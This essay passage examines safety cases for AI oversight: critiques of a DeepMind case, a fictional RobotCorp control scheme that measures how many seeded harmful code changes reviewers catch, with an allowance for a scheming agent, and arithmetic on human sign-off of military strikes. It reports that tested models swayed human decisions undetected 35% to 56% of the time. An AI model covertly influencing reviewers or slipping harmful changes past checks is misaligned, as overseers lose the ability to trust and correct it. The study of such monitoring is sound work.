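These examples refute the premise that people under oversight "cannot" cause severe harm. They do not show how often oversight fails, and the more modest premise that it catches 99% of serious errors could still be true. The reviewers also say their objections do not show that severe harm will occur.

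The reviewers also criticized DeepMind for not specifying who would review the AI's work, what authority they would have, how quickly they could intervene or how they would escalate a concern. This criticism would apply to almost any case based on sign-off. For example, a statement that "a human approves every strike" leaves the same details open. The reviewers added that AI may produce more output than people can check, and that automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure can weaken human review. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

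DeepMind had acknowledged several of these weaknesses, and the reviewers praised its safety case as unusually explicit. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve Gemini or had written it as research. The gaps are more serious if it was used for approval, because a research paper can leave defeaters open, but someone approving a system needs an estimate of the remaining risk and a reason to accept it.

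### A stated detection rate in place of an assumption

Barrett and new colleagues then tried to build a better case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026). Their case is about RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write some of the software for its robots, which work alongside people. The researchers at first adopted DeepMind's assumption that oversight would work as well on an AI as on employees, but withdrew it because no measurement could provide evidence for or against it.

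In its place, they claim that RobotCorp's checks will stop at least a share *E* of harmful code changes from entering the product. They define *E* as the share of seeded harmful changes that the checks catch, at a false-alarm rate that the developers can sustain. *E* is therefore a detection rate for the whole process, human and automated. Unlike the original assumption, the new claim could fail a test.

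The claim applies only to a particular version of the model, with specific supporting software and permissions. After any update, the agent may propose changes but not merge them into the product until the checks have passed new tests. Two people review each safety-relevant change, and they first read it without the agent's explanation. A proposed trial would test whether withholding the explanation helps by comparing how many faults reviewers catch with and without it.

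This is still a plan, as *E* has no value yet and the researchers list the supporting evidence as "to be gathered". The required value should eventually follow from the top claim, which limits the probability of unacceptable harm to 1 in 10,000 over three months and allows a quarter of that for scheming. Because the evidence was missing, Barrett and colleagues changed the decision that the case supports from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund further safety work.

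They also treat four old objections as moot, including that the agent will write more code than people can read, because the new claim no longer assumes that human reviewers can outperform the agent. But the amount of code still matters to the measurement. Overloaded reviewers may catch fewer errors, which would lower *E*, and a test with an unusually light workload would overstate *E*.

A military safety case would replace "a trained officer approves every strike" with a claim that an inspector could test. One such claim could be that reviewers who use a named version of the software and have at least ten minutes per entry reject at least 80% of seeded errors of four listed types and at most 5% of correct recommendations. If the software changed or the time fell to five minutes, the force would have to test the claim again.

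### Control by design and control by decision

Some critics think the emphasis on a human reviewer is itself part of the problem. In *Humanwashing*, a title modelled on "greenwashing", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that "human in the loop" has become a way to make AI decision systems sound safe without showing what the human contributes. They are writing about such systems in general, but their test of what effect the human has, and what evidence there is for it, also applies to military sign-off.

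A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, and also when the AI alone outperformed the humans alone. This is a serious warning against assuming that adding a person must improve results.

But a reviewer can lower overall accuracy and still reduce the number of wrong strikes. In an earlier example, 10 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and the reviewer rejected six of the wrong ones and about 50 correct ones. That lowers accuracy from 99% to about 95% but prevents six wrong strikes, a tradeoff many people would accept.

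Wilson and colleagues make a stronger argument when they quote the researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies can legitimise flawed algorithms. A force might accept software that gets 10% of its recommendations wrong because it believes reviewers catch 80% of the errors. If reviewers catch only 30%, wrong approvals make up 7% of all recommendations. Software with a 5% error share would have done less harm with no review at all.

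An alternative is to put more of the control into design, testing and monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs; systemic oversight, in which people study results over a longer period and then redesign the task or retrain the AI; and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. Sign-off is a form of real-time oversight, and Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs all three types.

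A reviewer who spots the pipes on the lorry prevents one mistake, while a designer who retrains the classifier on pictures of pipes under tarpaulins may prevent hundreds. In the safety case, halving the software's error share cuts wrong approvals to 0.5% (0.025 × 0.20), as does halving the reviewers' miss rate (0.05 × 0.10). But reviewers may become less attentive when errors are rarer, and if their miss rate rises to 40% as the error share falls to 2.5%, wrong approvals remain at 1%.

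Design and testing have limits too. The DeepMind reviewers argued that tests of a product cannot justify deployment unless the organisation also controls later changes, protects the tests themselves and gives somebody authority to stop an unsafe release. Tests also take place before a particular strike, so they cannot establish what a person watching the live video may notice, such as children who have gathered around the lorry.

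Others hold that a human must make the decision regardless of the detection rate. The Ministry of Defence bases its policy on "meaningful human control", which it links to human responsibility and accountability. One reason for this view is that a person can answer for a decision to kill in a way that software cannot. Another is that killing someone without a human having considered whether the death is justified violates that person's dignity. A third is that the legal rule of proportionality requires a judgment about the value of lives and military gains, which many lawyers do not regard as a calculation that should be delegated to a machine.

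The moral reasons for human control do not depend on humans being more accurate than software, but they do require that a person actually makes the decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. An officer who has 20 seconds and sees only "rocket launcher, 0.87" has hardly considered whether anyone should die. People who want human control for moral reasons therefore also need evidence about whether officers have the time, information and authority to decide.

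A force could claim separately that an informed and accountable person decides on every strike and that wrong approvals stay below a stated limit. A conscientious commander with an outdated list of hospitals could satisfy the first claim and fail the second, while an accurate system that struck without asking anyone could do the opposite. If both claims are called "oversight", it is easy to present evidence for one as if it supported the other.

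The two aims are often compatible. If a strike requires both a software check and a person's approval, and the person cannot override the software's refusal, adding the person cannot increase the number of wrong strikes as long as everything else stays the same. The person will, however, reject some correct targets. The aims conflict when people can override a correct refusal, or when waiting for approval leads to deaths, as it might during a missile attack. Anyone who insists on a human decision in those cases has to accept some additional deaths for the sake of accountability or dignity, and the safety case should include an estimate of how many.
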